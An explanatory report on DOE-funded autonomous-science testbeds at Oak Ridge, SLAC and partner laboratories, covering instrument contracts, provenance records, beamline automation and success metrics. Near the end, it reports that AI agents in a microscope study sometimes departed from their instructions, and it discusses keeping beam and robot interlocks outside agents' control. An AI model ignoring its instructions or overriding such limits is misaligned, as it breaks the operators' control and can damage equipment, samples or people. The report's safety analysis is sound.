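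Requiring a unit with every number would help, because the software could then convert "700 K" by itself. Several other faults would still get through:

- The crucible, the small pot that holds the sample, contains the wrong powder. The software would need a test of the contents to find out.
- The temperature is safe for the furnace but makes this particular powder release a toxic gas. The contract would need separate limits for each material.
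- The furnace's temperature sensor reads 50 degrees too low. A second sensor would reveal the disagreement.
- Each command is safe alone, but the next one takes the powder out into the air while it is hot enough to catch fire. Only a check of the whole workflow would catch this.

For these reasons, a furnace also needs a physical cutoff that turns off the power above a certain temperature, whatever the software has requested.

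INTERSECT can already do some of the checking. Its software development kit (SDK) compares requests with the types and limits a developer has declared, according to INTERSECT-SDK's *Pydantic*. The SDK is slightly lenient by default and may convert the text "700" into the number 700 unless the developer forbids it.

If a microservice fails while carrying out a request, the kit normally records the details in its own log instead of sending them to the program that made the request, according to INTERSECT-SDK's *Core Concepts*. This avoids leaking private information, but an agent that knows only that its request failed can't tell whether to correct it or call a person. Developers can choose to send an explanation, and they probably should when the instrument is a furnace.

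A robot skill could have a contract too. The contract for "pick up a crucible" might list the crucible sizes and weights the skill can handle, the sensors the robot needs, and the skill's success rate in tests. If the skill required a force sensor, a laboratory whose robot lacked one would know not to install it. Even with a contract, someone would still have to test or retrain the skill on a different arm.

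### What Oak Ridge has done with INTERSECT

The most developed example is metal 3D printing. A printed part heats and cools unevenly as the machine adds each layer, which leaves stresses that can warp or crack the metal. In a report on internally funded research, ORNL (2026) describes a system that adjusts the printer as it works.

Before printing, the software runs simulations to choose settings such as the laser power and the wait between layers. During the print, an infrared camera measures the surface temperature, and the software uses the images to correct its digital twin, a simulation of the part. The software then tries out several settings for the coming layers in the simulation, picks the one that brings the temperatures closest to the plan, and sends it to the printer. This works only if the simulation runs faster than the printing. The team made its code efficient enough to do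 this on a few processor cores, and sometimes on one.

The team demonstrated the method at VULCAN, an instrument at Oak Ridge's neutron source that can measure strain inside metal. ORNL's summary does not include a figure for how much the method reduced stress in the parts, so the demonstration supports the claim that the feedback loop works, but not yet that it makes better parts.

The same project also provides some evidence that shared software is worth having. The team used an INTERSECT microservice called Dial to choose the printing settings, and again to decide where VULCAN should measure strain next. An earlier method for measuring strain involved installing machine-learning software on VULCAN's control computer, which required special access. Researchers can now run the measurements from their laptops and watch the strain map fill in. However, this reuse was among cooperating teams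 at one laboratory, where sharing software is easiest.

Another team worked on separating radioactive isotopes for medicine and research. It wrote separate control software for the spectrometers, an eight-port pump and a machine that collects liquid in 80 vials. It also built a database of nearly 10,000 experiments, including published ones. The team sent its commands through a messaging tool called ZeroMQ, whereas the development kit that Brim and colleagues describe was built on RabbitMQ. Both are sensible choices, but a program written for one can't directly exchange messages with a program written for the other, so even INTERSECT's own projects apparently haven't always used a single interface.

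According to ORNL, researchers have also used INTERSECT's microservices to assess data from a field of 200 poplar variants, in a project that produced a soil-sampling robot. They describe this work as a proof of principle.

### AI agents and their mistakes

In December 2025, DOE selected an Oak Ridge project, "A Testbed for Multi-Agent Autonomous Science: From Lab Bench to Supercomputer," with Rafael Ferreira da Silva as principal investigator. The DOE Office of Science's list of selected projects gives no dollar amount or description for it. In a multi-agent system, several AI agents divide the work: one might plan an experiment while another runs simulations and a third analyzes the results. DOE hasn't explained how this testbed relates to TRACE, but the two overlap so much that it would be odd to keep them separate.

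Ferreira da Silva was also the first author of *A Grassroots Network and Community Roadmap for Interconnected Autonomous Science Laboratories* (2025), a plan for linking automated laboratories across the country. The co-authors include Abolhasani and researchers from Argonne and SLAC, so at least some people at three of the four lead laboratories have already worked together on the problem.

Oak Ridge has built several components that such agents would need. *Secure API-Driven Research Automation to Accelerate Scientific Discovery* (2025) describes S3M, which lets approved outside programs and AI agents start jobs on the lab's supercomputers and stream data to them. In *AI Agents for Enabling Autonomous Experiments*, Rosendo, DeWitt and colleagues (2025) describe a system in which a scientist makes a request in ordinary language and AI agents coordinate a printing experiment with a supercomputer.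 They tested it from start to finish with a simulated version of the manufacturing facility. The system reduced the work of coordination, but a simulated test can't show how the agents would handle physical faults such as a blocked nozzle.

The agents' mistakes could be serious. *PROV-AGENT* (Souza, Gueroudji et al., 2025) describes a version of the metal-printing system in which an agent uses GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, to choose the settings for each layer. The agent takes its earlier choices into account, so a single error can affect later layers, and a print can have thousands. The paper presents a tool for tracing such errors but does not measure how often they happen. GPT-4o is also an old model by now, so its error rate would be a poor guide to how often current agents make mistakes.

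In the AutoLabs tests at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, the robot could not fully carry out some instructions that had loaded without error. Those failures were not necessarily dangerous, but like the 700-degree mistake, they show that an instruction can be valid in form and still fail in practice.

### From simulation to real equipment

DOE has not described TRACE's mixed-fidelity tests, but such tests usually combine simulated parts with real ones. "Fidelity" means how closely a test resembles the real thing. Suppose a robot arm has to carry a crucible to a furnace and then to an X-ray instrument. If the simulated furnace follows the same interface contract as the real one, engineers can run the same workflow on both and replace the simulated machines with real ones one at a time.

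| Stage | What is real | Hazards it can reveal | Hazards it will probably miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Only the control software | Steps in a dangerous order; two robots heading for the same spot; a bad response to a power cut | Anything the simulation leaves out |
| Partly real | The arm and an empty crucible | Collisions; a weak grip; late or lost messages | Heat, fumes and dust |
| Fully real | Everything, with a harmless sample first | Overheating; debris; a crucible that sticks to the furnace | Rare faults; hazards of materials not yet tried |

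At the stage when only part of the setup is real, it would also make sense to test the real furnace with a simulated arm. Engineers could then see how long the furnace takes to cool before anything has to reach inside.

Oak Ridge's metal printer shows why the last stage matters, because one hazard appeared only when the printer ran with the neutron beam. During an initial experiment at VULCAN, flakes of oxide came off the printed parts, and the beam had made them radioactive, so safety staff decided that the printer needed an enclosure. A simulation of heat in the metal would not have predicted this. A test of the printer without the beam might have produced the flakes, but they would not have been radioactive.

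The team added the enclosure and a rotating stage, which let it print several samples without opening the shielded room. The redesign made the experiment safer and much faster.

Mixed tests can be dangerous because the simulated and real furnaces accept identical commands. An engineer who picks the wrong furnace from a menu could heat the real one while someone is working on it. Cutting the real furnace's power during simulated tests is a much better safeguard than an on-screen warning.

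### From a sample to a published figure

When an experiment passes through several robots, programs and AI agents, it can be hard to work out where a number came from. Oak Ridge has two prototypes that could help. The first, in the Autonomous Chemistry Laboratory, tracks samples and links each one to the files the instruments produce, according to ORNL. The second, PROV-AGENT, adds AI agents' decisions to the record. Both follow a web standard called PROV, which links each piece of data to the activity that produced it and to the person or program responsible.

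TRACE's "end-to-end" provenance would need to join these two kinds of record. For the invented sample 412, the result might look like this:

1. **Preparation.** A robot weighs 2.003 grams of powder into a crucible. The record links the sample number to the supplier's batch, the balance and the version of the robot skill.
2. **Decision.** An AI agent chooses 827 °C. The record keeps the prompt, the response, the name and settings of the language model, and the earlier results that the agent used.
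3. **Heating.** The furnace returns its temperature log, which goes into the record with the exact command and the version of the contract.
4. **Measurement.** The X-ray instrument saves a raw data file under the sample number.
5. **Analysis.** A program turns the file into a single value, the percentage of the powder that reacted. The record links that value to the file, the program's version and its settings.
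6. **Publication.** A short script draws a graph of 30 samples for a journal article. Each point has a link to its value.

If the point for sample 412 looks suspiciously high, a researcher can follow the links backward and perhaps discover that the furnace's sensor was off by 15 degrees that week. The researcher can then follow the links forward from the furnace to find every other sample it heated that week, and correct or remove those points too. Souza and colleagues designed PROV-AGENT to support both kinds of search, and tried it on a workflow that imitated the metal-printing system.

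Another laboratory could use the record to rerun the analysis on the raw X-ray file, and should get almost exactly the same value. If its furnace followed the same contract, the laboratory could also send the same command and apply the same 5-degree test of success. The new powder might still react differently because it came from another batch or because the air was damp. The record would show that the batches differed, but it would show the damp air only if someone had measured the humidity.

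The laboratory could not count on repeating the agent's decision, because a language model can give different answers to the same prompt, and the company that runs the model may have withdrawn it. Repeating the chemistry doesn't require repeating the decision, because the record includes the temperature the agent chose. But to evaluate the agent, the laboratory would have to run it many times and count how often it chose a suitable temperature.

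It would also need to know that it had the same agent. The 2025 version of Oak Ridge's software saves details of the language model but only a name and an identification number for the agent. If someone had since changed the agent's tools, the record would not show it. PROV-AGENT's design already has a place for the version of those tools, so this gap should be fairly easy to fill.

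## SPIRE at SLAC: autonomous experiments at X-ray and electron facilities

The SPIRE team wants to automate experiments at SLAC's X-ray laser and its other X-ray and electron facilities. The laser can fire a million pulses a second, so an AI agent will be far too slow to make some of the decisions. By contrast, an agent that sends a furnace a request to heat a sample, as in the TRACE example, usually has minutes to correct a mistake.

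The Department of Energy (DOE) says SPIRE will connect sample-handling robots, intelligent detectors, accelerator and instrument controls, and computers ranging from small ones beside the detector to supercomputers. It also lists a "persistent experiment state," which it does not define. DOE expects the team to produce methods, interfaces, digital twins and benchmark tasks that other user facilities can adapt.

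Angelo Dragone, a deputy associate director at SLAC, leads the project with Auralee Edelen, who heads machine learning for the laboratory's accelerators. The partners are Stanford University, the University of Chicago, and the Argonne, Brookhaven and Lawrence Berkeley national laboratories, with industry advisers, according to AZoM's *Agentic Frameworks Automate Battery Sample Imaging From Acquisition to Analysis* (2026), which reprints SLAC's announcement. Argonne and Brookhaven lead MAESTRO and DART, so SPIRE has a direct route to those projects' robot skills and tests.

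SLAC plans to have an AI agent interpret data and adjust the experiment as it runs, directing robot arms and making fine changes to the X-ray beam. The laboratory says the testbed will involve every part of its large X-ray and electron facilities. That is very ambitious for a project that would get $2.5 million a year if DOE split the money equally, so a few thorough demonstrations seem more likely.

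### How a beamline works

A beamline combines a system for delivering X-rays with a station for experiments, as *Computer, Is My Experiment Finished?* (2022) explains. It has four main parts:

1. **The source** produces X-rays from fast electrons. SLAC's synchrotron, the Stanford Synchrotron Radiation Lightsource (SSRL), is a ring about 768 feet around. Magnets bend the electrons' path, and the electrons give off X-rays each time they change direction. SLAC's X-ray laser, the Linac Coherent Light Source (LCLS), instead sends electrons down a straight accelerator and shakes them from side to side with magnets, which produces extremely short, bright pulses.
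2. **The optics**, mostly mirrors and slits, focus the beam and remove unwanted X-rays.
3. **The sample** scatters the X-rays in a pattern that depends on how its atoms are arranged.
4. **The detector** records the pattern, and software works backward from it to the structure.

A ring can supply many beamlines at once, but some facilities can run only one experiment at a time and can't accommodate all the scientists who want to use them. Visiting teams spend a good part of their time aligning the sample, according to Northeastern University's *This AI scientist can run an X-ray experiment* (2026). *EAA* (2026) notes that tuning the optics and searching for interesting features are also repetitive and slow.

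Faster detectors have made sample handling a larger share of the time an experiment takes. Around 2000, one image of a battery took several minutes, but by 2022 a Brookhaven beamline could take it in a fraction of a second. Suppose an image once took three minutes and changing the sample took two. A hundred samples would take 8 hours and 20 minutes. If an image now takes half a second, imaging is 360 times as fast, but the same hundred samples still take 3 hours and 21 minutes. The whole experiment is only 2.5 times as fast because changing samples now takes up more than 99% of the time.

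The samples studied at SLAC also vary widely, from plant stems and battery cells to fusion fuel targets and ancient manuscripts. Argyriou (2026) points out in *Neutron and photon science facilities at a crossroads* that the tens of thousands of researchers who use the world's X-ray and neutron facilities each year bring their own samples and questions, whereas a particle collider is used to study one large question.

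### One experiment, from microseconds to hours

LCLS will produce up to a million X-ray pulses and 40 terabytes of data per second, according to Stanford University's *How SLAC is powering America’s AI science transformation*. Those maximum rates work out to 40 megabytes per pulse, though many experiments will need less.

SPIRE's team has not published a detailed plan for an experiment, so this example is invented. Suppose researchers want to see how a protein changes shape after a flash of light. A thin jet of liquid carries tiny protein crystals through the X-ray beam. A laser flashes, and an X-ray pulse hits the jet a chosen time later. The researchers can build up a film of the protein moving by varying this delay.

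| Decision | Time available | What decides | Where the computing is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep or discard an image | About a microsecond | Small neural network | Chip beside the detector |
| Correct the beam's position | Milliseconds | Feedback formula | Accelerator control system |
| Move the jet or change the vial | Seconds to minutes | Camera software and a robot | Computer at the beamline |
| Choose the next delay | Minutes to hours | AI agent, within the scientists' limits | Supercomputer |

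Most pulses would hit only liquid. If one in 50 hits a crystal, discarding the other images cuts the data from 40 terabytes a second to 0.8. Keeping only the 1% of each remaining image around the bright spots cuts it further to 8 gigabytes a second, or about 29 terabytes an hour, which a computing center could store and analyze.

Field-programmable gate arrays (FPGAs) are chips that suit this job because engineers can configure their circuits for one calculation and run many parts of that calculation at once. LCLS lists an FPGA version of SpeckleNN, a neural network that sorts X-ray scattering patterns.

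The chip can take longer than a microsecond over each image if it works on several at once and has enough memory to hold them, but it must still average a million images a second. If it processed only 990,000, its backlog would grow by 10,000 images, or 400 gigabytes, every second. A computer in another building would also build up a backlog unless the link to it could carry all 40 terabytes a second.

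Nobody can recover a discarded image, so a biased filter could ruin the experiment. If it often missed the faint patterns from small crystals, the final result would describe only the large ones. The team could guard against this by saving a random one in every 100,000 rejected images, so that someone could later check what the filter was discarding. This would save about ten images a second and add only 5% to the stored data.

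The beam also drifts as equipment warms up or vibrates. A controller measures its position and moves it back, and here a delay can be worse than doing nothing. Suppose the beam jumps 10 micrometers to one side, and each correction cancels the whole error that the controller last measured. With an up-to-date measurement, the beam returns to the center in one step. If the measurement is one step old, the position follows

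xₜ₊₁ = xₜ − xₜ₋₁

and the beam goes 10, 10, 0, −10, −10, 0, 10 and so on, swinging from side to side forever. Smaller corrections would stop the swinging but take longer to work. This is why the controller sits near the accelerator and uses a simple formula. An AI agent could still help by choosing the controller's settings or diagnosing why the beam keeps drifting.

Moving the jet is slower, physical work. If the nozzle partly clogs, the jet bends and the crystals miss the beam. A camera could detect this within a second or so, and motors could move the nozzle to realign the jet. A robot could also replace the vial of crystals when it runs out. A person would have to stop the beam and enter the shielded room, which might take ten minutes. If the jet uses 20 microliters a minute, a one-milliliter vial lasts 50 minutes, and a bent jet left unnoticed for ten minutes wastes a fifth of the crystals,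 which may have taken months to grow.

Choosing the next delay requires some analysis. Random error usually shrinks with the square root of the number of images, so four times as much data halves it. If one hour at a delay of two picoseconds (trillionths of a second) gives a 2% uncertainty, reaching 1% takes three more hours. With three hours left, an AI agent could recommend improving that measurement or spending an hour on each of three new delays. The advice would still be useful if a supercomputer took several minutes to process the images, but not if the analysis took a week, because the team's time at the facility would be over.

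Pamela Schleissner, a research associate at LCLS, says analysis that used to take days or weeks can now happen during the experiment, according to Stanford University. If that holds for many types of samples, choosing the next measurement may be one of the easier parts of SPIRE to automate.

### Keeping track when something breaks

"Persistent experiment state" probably means a shared record of the experiment's current condition that is constantly updated and survives program or machine restarts. It would include the sample in the beam, the instrument settings, the detector's calibration, and which measurements the system has finished. The software uses this record to check the experiment's current state, whereas a provenance record holds the history of a result.

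Suppose the protein experiment begins an hour of measurements at 1:35 a.m. with vial 7. At 2:10, part of the detector starts reading 10% too low. Monitoring software detects the problem at 2:15 and restarts the detector, but the restart also crashes the program running the experiment.

Without a persistent state, the program restarts with no record of the last 40 minutes. It has no record that vial 7 is in the holder, so the robot may try to push another vial into the same place. The program also can't separate the five minutes of bad images from the 35 minutes of good ones. If it keeps them all, the weak signal may look like a change in the protein when the images are analyzed. If it discards them all and recalibrates for six minutes, the fault wastes 46 minutes.

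With a persistent state, the program looks up the vial, the delay and the progress so far. The detector's routine checks show that the readings changed at 2:10, so the program marks the later images as suspect. It then recalibrates the detector and measures for the remaining 25 minutes, having lost 11 minutes to the fault.

The state record has to be on a different computer from the program, or one crash could disable both. The record can also be wrong. For example, a technician might have removed vial 7 during the restart, so the robot should scan the vial's barcode before it continues. SPIRE's team could test both safeguards with little effort by deliberately crashing each program in a simulated run.

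### The AI X-ray Scientist

SLAC has already helped develop an agent similar to the one SPIRE needs. The AI X-ray Scientist, described in the July 2026 issue of *Nature Machine Intelligence*, uses an off-the-shelf language model to move equipment, collect data and read the detector. Zhantao Chen's article on the system focused on aligning samples at a synchrotron, according to the Texas Materials Institute. The work led to the broader question of whether AI could reason through an experiment much as a human scientist does.

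Alignment is fiddly because a crystal produces a bright spot only at particular angles. X-rays that reflect from neighboring layers of atoms strengthen each other when

λ = 2d sin θ

where λ is the X-rays' wavelength, d is the distance between the layers and θ is the angle between the beam and the layers. With a wavelength of 0.1 nanometers and layers 0.2 nanometers apart, sin θ is 0.25 and θ is about 14.5 degrees. The detector then has to sit at twice that angle, 29 degrees from the direct beam.

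The scientist knows d but not which way the crystal is facing. Searching blindly through 10 degrees of tilt in two directions, in steps of 0.1 degrees, means trying 10,000 positions. At one a second, that takes almost three hours. A good operator narrows the search by using each spot that appears. One spot shows which way one set of layers is facing, but the crystal could still be rotated about that direction. A spot from another set of layers usually determines the rotation, and software can then calculate where to find every other spot.

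The developers tested the system at a SLAC X-ray facility in what Northeastern University calls a "simulated experiment." The agent chose its tools, sent commands to the diffractometer (the device that turns the crystal and detector), analyzed the patterns and worked out the crystal's orientation. When a motor on the alignment equipment behaved unexpectedly, the agent detected this, changed its approach and applied what it had learned to later steps.

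The agent's recovery from the motor fault is the most impressive part, since a fixed script might have continued with the crystal in the wrong position. But Northeastern doesn't report how often the agent succeeded or how its speed compared with a person's, and we can't tell from one fault how it would handle others. Alignment is also a forgiving first task for AI, because the answer is easy to check. If the agent has the orientation right, the next spot appears where it predicted.

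People still decided what to study and gave the agent general guidance. Arun Bansil, a physicist at Northeastern who worked on the system, expects scientists to keep designing experiments and interpreting results while AI does more of the instrument adjustment.

Using an off-the-shelf model should make the method cheaper to copy. But a general model's knowledge of physics is a poor predictor of how well it will run an instrument. *Evaluating large language model agents for automation of atomic force microscopy* tested AI agents on a microscope that feels a surface with a fine tip. Models that excelled at answering questions about materials did poorly in the laboratory, and small changes to the wording of instructions affected the results. Newer models may well avoid many of those mistakes, but each facility will still need to test them on its own equipment.

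### Real-time AI for the American Science Cloud

The American Science Cloud is the part of the Genesis Mission that provides shared data, AI models and computing. SLAC contributes a data center that serves more than two dozen DOE science projects. It also runs a "sandbox" for streaming AI, where scientists can test combinations of computer hardware and trained models on data that arrives continuously and very fast.

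SPIRE could use such a sandbox to compare filters before installing one at a detector. Engineers would replay recorded images at full speed, measure how many crystals each filter missed, and check whether it kept up. A slightly less accurate filter could be the better choice if the more accurate one fell behind.

SLAC researchers are also building digital twins of accelerators and AI agents that can consult logbooks, schedules and technical reports. Edelen works on this too, in a multi-laboratory project called MOAT, so SPIRE probably won't have to write its accelerator software from scratch. Operators at accelerators around the world already use SLAC's machine-learning tools to help tune electron beams and diagnose faults.

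The cloud is suitable only for slower decisions. Argonne is about 3,000 kilometers from SLAC, so a signal in optical fiber takes at least 30 milliseconds to go there and back. At the maximum rate, 30,000 X-ray pulses would arrive in that time. That delay would be too long for filtering each image as it arrives, but it hardly matters for choosing which sample to measure next.

### The robot at Berkeley's Advanced Light Source

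SPIRE's tools are supposed to work at other facilities too. The Advanced Light Source (ALS), a synchrotron at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, offers some evidence about how hard that will be.

Its Beamline 7.3.3 has a robot for measuring thin films, such as those in flexible displays. Before, someone had to stay at the beamline and change each small set of samples by hand. Now, according to O’Gallagher, in an article for the ALS, the process goes like this:

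1. A scientist enters the details of the samples in a web portal, which produces a QR code for each set.
2. The scientist puts the samples on a tray table, which holds hundreds, and starts the sequence.
3. A robot arm picks up a set, scans its code and places it in a chamber filled with helium, which reduces unwanted scattering from air.
4. The system aligns the samples and collects the data.
5. The arm returns the set to the table and fetches the next one.

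No one has to be present once the sequence starts, but the robot doesn't choose what to measure. The team compares it to a robot barista, which makes the coffee you order. In the next phase, the team plans to add AI that analyzes the data immediately and a robot that makes new films in response. The team also still has to extend the automated workflow to samples sensitive to air or temperature.

More than 20 people at the ALS contributed, including engineers and instrument specialists. Much of their work, such as the sample database and web portal, could be useful elsewhere, but the arm's route into the helium chamber and its grip on the samples are specific to this beamline. Brookhaven's overnight robot test also depended on prepared holders and printed markers.

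The ALS will soon replace this beamline with a brighter one in a different part of the building, which will be an unusually good test of how closely the robot depends on its surroundings, because the scientists and the type of measurement will be mostly the same. SPIRE would have more reason for optimism if two people could get the robot working there in a week, but if it takes 20 people another year, SPIRE should not expect its robots to move easily between laboratories.

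Software seems to move between facilities more easily. *A General Bayesian Algorithm for the Autonomous Alignment of Beamlines* (2024) drew on work at two beamlines at Brookhaven and one at the ALS. Chan, Ha and colleagues later added AI agents at the same ALS beamline, as described in *Orchestrating agentic systems at ALS beamline 5.3.1 with Osprey and Bluesky* (2026). Bluesky, which runs the measurements there, began as control software at Brookhaven.

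Image analysis may be even easier to transfer between facilities, because they can share it without connecting it to their motors. The SYNAPS-I project is developing AI tools for facilities including the ALS, LCLS, SSRL and the light sources at Argonne and Brookhaven, according to Berkeley Lab (2026). In one plant study, AI cut the time needed to mark water-filled and air-filled vessels from about a month by hand to eight minutes, Argyriou reports. At SSRL, researchers are building a "one-click" version for 3D images of materials such as battery cathodes.

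### What an error costs, and what AI should not control

Mistakes most often result in lost time. If a visiting team has 60 hours and a misaligned crystal spoils six of them, the team loses a tenth of its data and may wait months for another chance. A robot does little harm if it drops a common powder, but if it tears a page of an ancient manuscript, the page can't be replaced. X-rays can also damage a sample, so an agent that keeps repeating a measurement to reduce the uncertainty may destroy it.

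The detector is also at risk, because a well-formed crystal can concentrate enough X-rays in one spot to damage it. LCLS is developing CoyoteProtector, a computer vision program to protect detectors during experiments on crystals of small molecules. An AI agent that took two seconds to read an image and respond would be too slow, because up to two million more pulses could arrive in that time.

DOE has not said which controls SPIRE's agents will be able to change. General engineering practice suggests keeping these independent of them:

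- the interlocks that turn off the beam when someone opens the shielded room
- the protection system that stops the electrons if they stray toward the accelerator's walls
- a hardware limit on the X-rays reaching the detector
- the robot's maximum force and speed, and its emergency stop
- a maximum X-ray dose for each irreplaceable sample, which the scientists set beforehand

An agent could read the status of all five and plan around them, but it should not be able to raise a limit or switch one off.

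Berkeley Lab has published useful practices for letting an agent change controls. Its Accelerator Assistant, which helps run the ALS, writes a plan that staff can review before it operates any hardware. The underlying software, Osprey, identifies and restricts commands that change a setting, because these can do much more harm than reading a sensor. In one experiment, the agent moved a set of magnets through 30 gap settings in both directions, measured the beam's height five times at each, and plotted the results.

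At the ALS beamline, Chan and colleagues restrict the agent further. It can combine tested procedures, such as an energy scan, but the control system checks and runs them. This makes an invented or badly formed command much less dangerous. The restriction may also prevent a clever recovery like the AI X-ray Scientist's if the faulty motor needs a command that no one has approved. SPIRE could let the agent propose such a command and ask a person to allow it, though the experiment may have to wait if this happens overnight.

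Written instructions are a weaker safeguard. In the microscope study, AI agents sometimes departed from their instructions, which the researchers called "sleepwalking." Telling an agent never to exceed a certain beam intensity is sensible, but the beam also needs a physical limit, for the same reason that the furnace in the TRACE example needs a power cutoff.

Staff also need to know how to take over from the agent. Argyriou warns that many of the scientists who understand these instruments best are retiring, while their successors learn to use AI without gaining the same experience. Practicing alignment by hand would use some beam time, but it would prepare staff for times when the agent gets stuck.

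## How the four projects compare and how success could be measured

According to the Department of Energy (DOE), MAESTRO will develop robot capabilities that improve with experience, DART will stress-test them, TRACE will connect and package them so that other laboratories can reproduce them, and SPIRE will use them at large facilities. DOE hasn't explained how work will pass from one project to the next, so the example below is invented.

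### One skill in four projects

Suppose the skill is loading a sample holder. A robot takes a small metal holder from a tray and seats it in the mount of an X-ray instrument.

Argonne's MAESTRO team trains a robot arm to do this in its sandbox, then improves the skill with records from the proving grounds. Before Brookhaven can test it, Argonne has to hand over the trained model, a simulation of the arm and mount, and a definition of success, such as "seated within 0.1 millimeters of center." Brookhaven also needs to know which conditions the training covered. Otherwise, it may spend weeks testing the skill with the same tray and lighting used in training, and overestimate how well it works.

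Brookhaven's DART team searches for failures and finds that frost on a cold holder keeps it from seating properly. Argonne retrains the skill. Once the new version passes, Brookhaven gives Oak Ridge the failure rate, the number of trials and the range of conditions tested.

Oak Ridge's TRACE team writes those limits into a contract, connects the skill to a standard interface, and tests it in another laboratory with a different robot arm. SLAC then needs the software, the contract and a short set of tests to run after installation.

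SLAC's SPIRE team installs the skill at a beamline, where the robot has to wait for the beam to shut off, scan the barcode and load the holder during a visiting team's limited time. Failures here are especially valuable because they did not appear in the earlier tests, so SLAC needs a way to send records of them back to Argonne and Brookhaven.

The first handover is the most likely to cause trouble, because MAESTRO's skills are supposed to keep changing. Supporting a failure rate of 0.1% would take 3,000 trials without a failure, or just over six days of nonstop work at one trial every three minutes. A single failure would extend the test to nearly ten days. If Argonne released a new version every week, Brookhaven would often be testing one that was already out of date. The teams would have to agree to freeze a version for testing and decide which later changes were small enough for a shorter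 test.

Passing everything from one project to the next would also be slow. If the projects last three years and each stage takes nine months, SLAC would receive its first finished skill after 27 months, so SPIRE will almost certainly have to start with its own robots and skills.

### Overlap and coordination

DOE's descriptions of MAESTRO, TRACE and SPIRE mention digital twins, and DART's "adversarial digital counterparts" are probably digital twins too. MAESTRO and TRACE are meant to produce reusable skills. MAESTRO and DART will study whether skills transfer, and TRACE and SPIRE will work on interfaces.

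Some of this duplication is useful. If Brookhaven tests a skill only in Argonne's simulation, any mistakes in that simulation will affect the test, so a second simulation is worth having. But if Argonne and Oak Ridge store skills in different formats, engineers will have to convert every skill before they can package it.

DOE favored complementary projects, but the slides Kapoor presented to applicants, the Office of Science bulletin on the call and the October announcement do not mention a requirement to share formats or schedules. The individual awards could still include one. By contrast, NSF's *Test Bed* (2025), the call for its cloud laboratories, requires the winning teams to develop common laboratory protocols and data standards together.

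The four teams have other ways to coordinate. Argonne and Brookhaven are partners in SPIRE, but SLAC's list of partners does not include Oak Ridge, the laboratory responsible for packaging the skills. According to the Department of Energy (DOE), the Genesis Mission also has a consortium with working groups on data standards and on robotics. DOE describes the groups as a way to form partnerships, so they could suggest a common format but probably couldn't impose one.

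The hardest tests in the table below are a judgment based on each project's goals. The last row lists relevant earlier work at the lead laboratories, but DOE has named only INTERSECT as a project's starting point.

| | MAESTRO | DART | TRACE | SPIRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Main question** | Do robots improve with use, and does the improvement carry over? | When is a robot's autonomy reliable, transferable and scientifically valid? | Can other laboratories reproduce and reuse the work? | Can autonomy work at a large running facility? |
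| **Setting** | A sandbox and several proving grounds | Simulations and different types of robot | Connected laboratories, starting with Oak Ridge's system | X-ray and electron facilities |
| **Main outputs** | Self-improving infrastructure, robot skills | Failure atlas, robot-learning methods | Capability contracts, provenance records, rerunnable tests | Interfaces, digital twins, benchmark tasks |
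| **Hardest test** | A laboratory that supplied no training data | A correct movement that gives a wrong result | Installation without Oak Ridge's help | A fault during a visiting team's experiment |
| **Existing base** | MADSci, Rapid Prototyping Lab | Robot trials at NSLS-II | INTERSECT | LCLS, SSRL, AI X-ray Scientist |

### What DOE expects to get

DOE expects the four projects to produce software, robot skills, benchmark tasks, datasets, trained models, safety practices, training material, open interfaces, digital-twin environments and provenance records. Its stated aim is for other DOE scientists to reuse and build on the results, which it values above four separate demonstrations. The teams could publish everything on the list and still miss that aim. A library of 200 robot skills, for example, would be of little use if no other laboratory could get any of them to work. A more informative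 measure would be the number of outside laboratories that install a skill and are still using it a year later.

### The call's five measures

Kapoor's slides told applicants to plan for quantitative measurement and gave five examples, without definitions or targets. Reasonable definitions would be:

- *Time-to-result*: the time from a scientist's request to a usable answer.
- *Mean time between human interventions*: the robot's operating time divided by the number of times a person had to step in.
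- *Reproducibility and provenance*: whether repeating the experiment gives the same result, and whether the records are complete enough for someone else to repeat it.
- *Task success rate*: the share of attempts that achieve their goal.
- *Generalization across tasks or sites*: how well the robot performs on a new job or in a new laboratory.

Suppose two robots load sample holders for 24 hours. Each attempts 480, or one every three minutes.

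| | Robot A | Robot B |
|---|---|---|
| Holders loaded correctly | 475 (99%) | 456 (95%) |
| Human interventions | 48 | 2 |
| Mean time between interventions | 30 minutes | 12 hours |

Robot A has the better success rate, but its team counted a holder as correctly loaded even if a person had straightened it in the gripper. If each of the 48 interventions prevented a failure, Robot A succeeded without help only 427 times, or 89%. When Robot B can't load a holder, it usually puts the holder in a reject tray and moves on to the next one.

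Suppose the staff go home for ten hours, and each robot stops the first time it needs help. If problems occur at random, Robot A will run for about half an hour on average and load about ten holders. Robot B has a 43% chance of running the full ten hours and will load about 130 holders on average. For a visiting team with three days at a beamline, Robot B is far more useful.

The time between interventions can mislead too. A robot that can't detect a dropped holder won't send an alert, so it could run all night while the instrument measured an empty mount. Also, if a robot jams once in every 100 holders, halving its speed doubles the time between jams without making it more reliable. Reporting samples per intervention would correct for differences in speed.

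A team can shorten the time-to-result by leaving out control samples or repeat measurements. The figure also depends on whether it includes setup time. If engineers spend three weeks programming a two-hour experiment, the first scientist to use it waits three weeks for a result, but later users may wait only two hours. A-Lab's first run took 17 days, but its developers were still correcting their account of the results more than two years later.

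Results can be reproducible but wrong. Ten repeat experiments in a furnace with a faulty temperature sensor may agree perfectly, and even a complete provenance record would not prevent the mistake.

Reporting generalization only as the drop in a robot's performance between laboratories is misleading. A robot whose success rate falls from 98% to 85% when it moves loses 13 percentage points, but it still performs better in both laboratories than a robot that succeeds 60% of the time everywhere and shows no drop.

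None of the five measures directly tests whether the scientific answer is correct. For example, a robot could deliver contaminated samples quickly, repeatedly and without help at several sites. Kapoor's slides separately advised applicants to explain how they would measure "scientific value," and DART's work on scientific validity could fill this gap. It would help if each team reported all five measures from the same run, with definitions fixed beforehand, and let another project's team score it.

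Each proposal had to include measurable milestones and an evaluation plan. DOE has not published them, so outsiders can't yet tell what the teams have promised to achieve.

### Do laboratories adopt shared software?

The argument for shared infrastructure is that many laboratories can use one laboratory's work instead of repeating it. Bluesky, the measurement software that began at Brookhaven's NSLS-II, is an encouraging precedent. Blop, an alignment tool that works with Bluesky, cut the alignment of one NSLS-II beamline from more than an hour to five minutes and halved the time at another, according to *Bluesky and Photon Beamline Integration Challenges in AI/ML-Driven Experimental Facilities* (Rakitin, 2026). Scientists have also used Blop at the Advanced Light Source in California and at BESSY II in Berlin. A standard shared by many facilities lets the developers apply the same tools "with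 relatively little effort," according to *A General Bayesian Algorithm for the Autonomous Alignment of Beamlines*.

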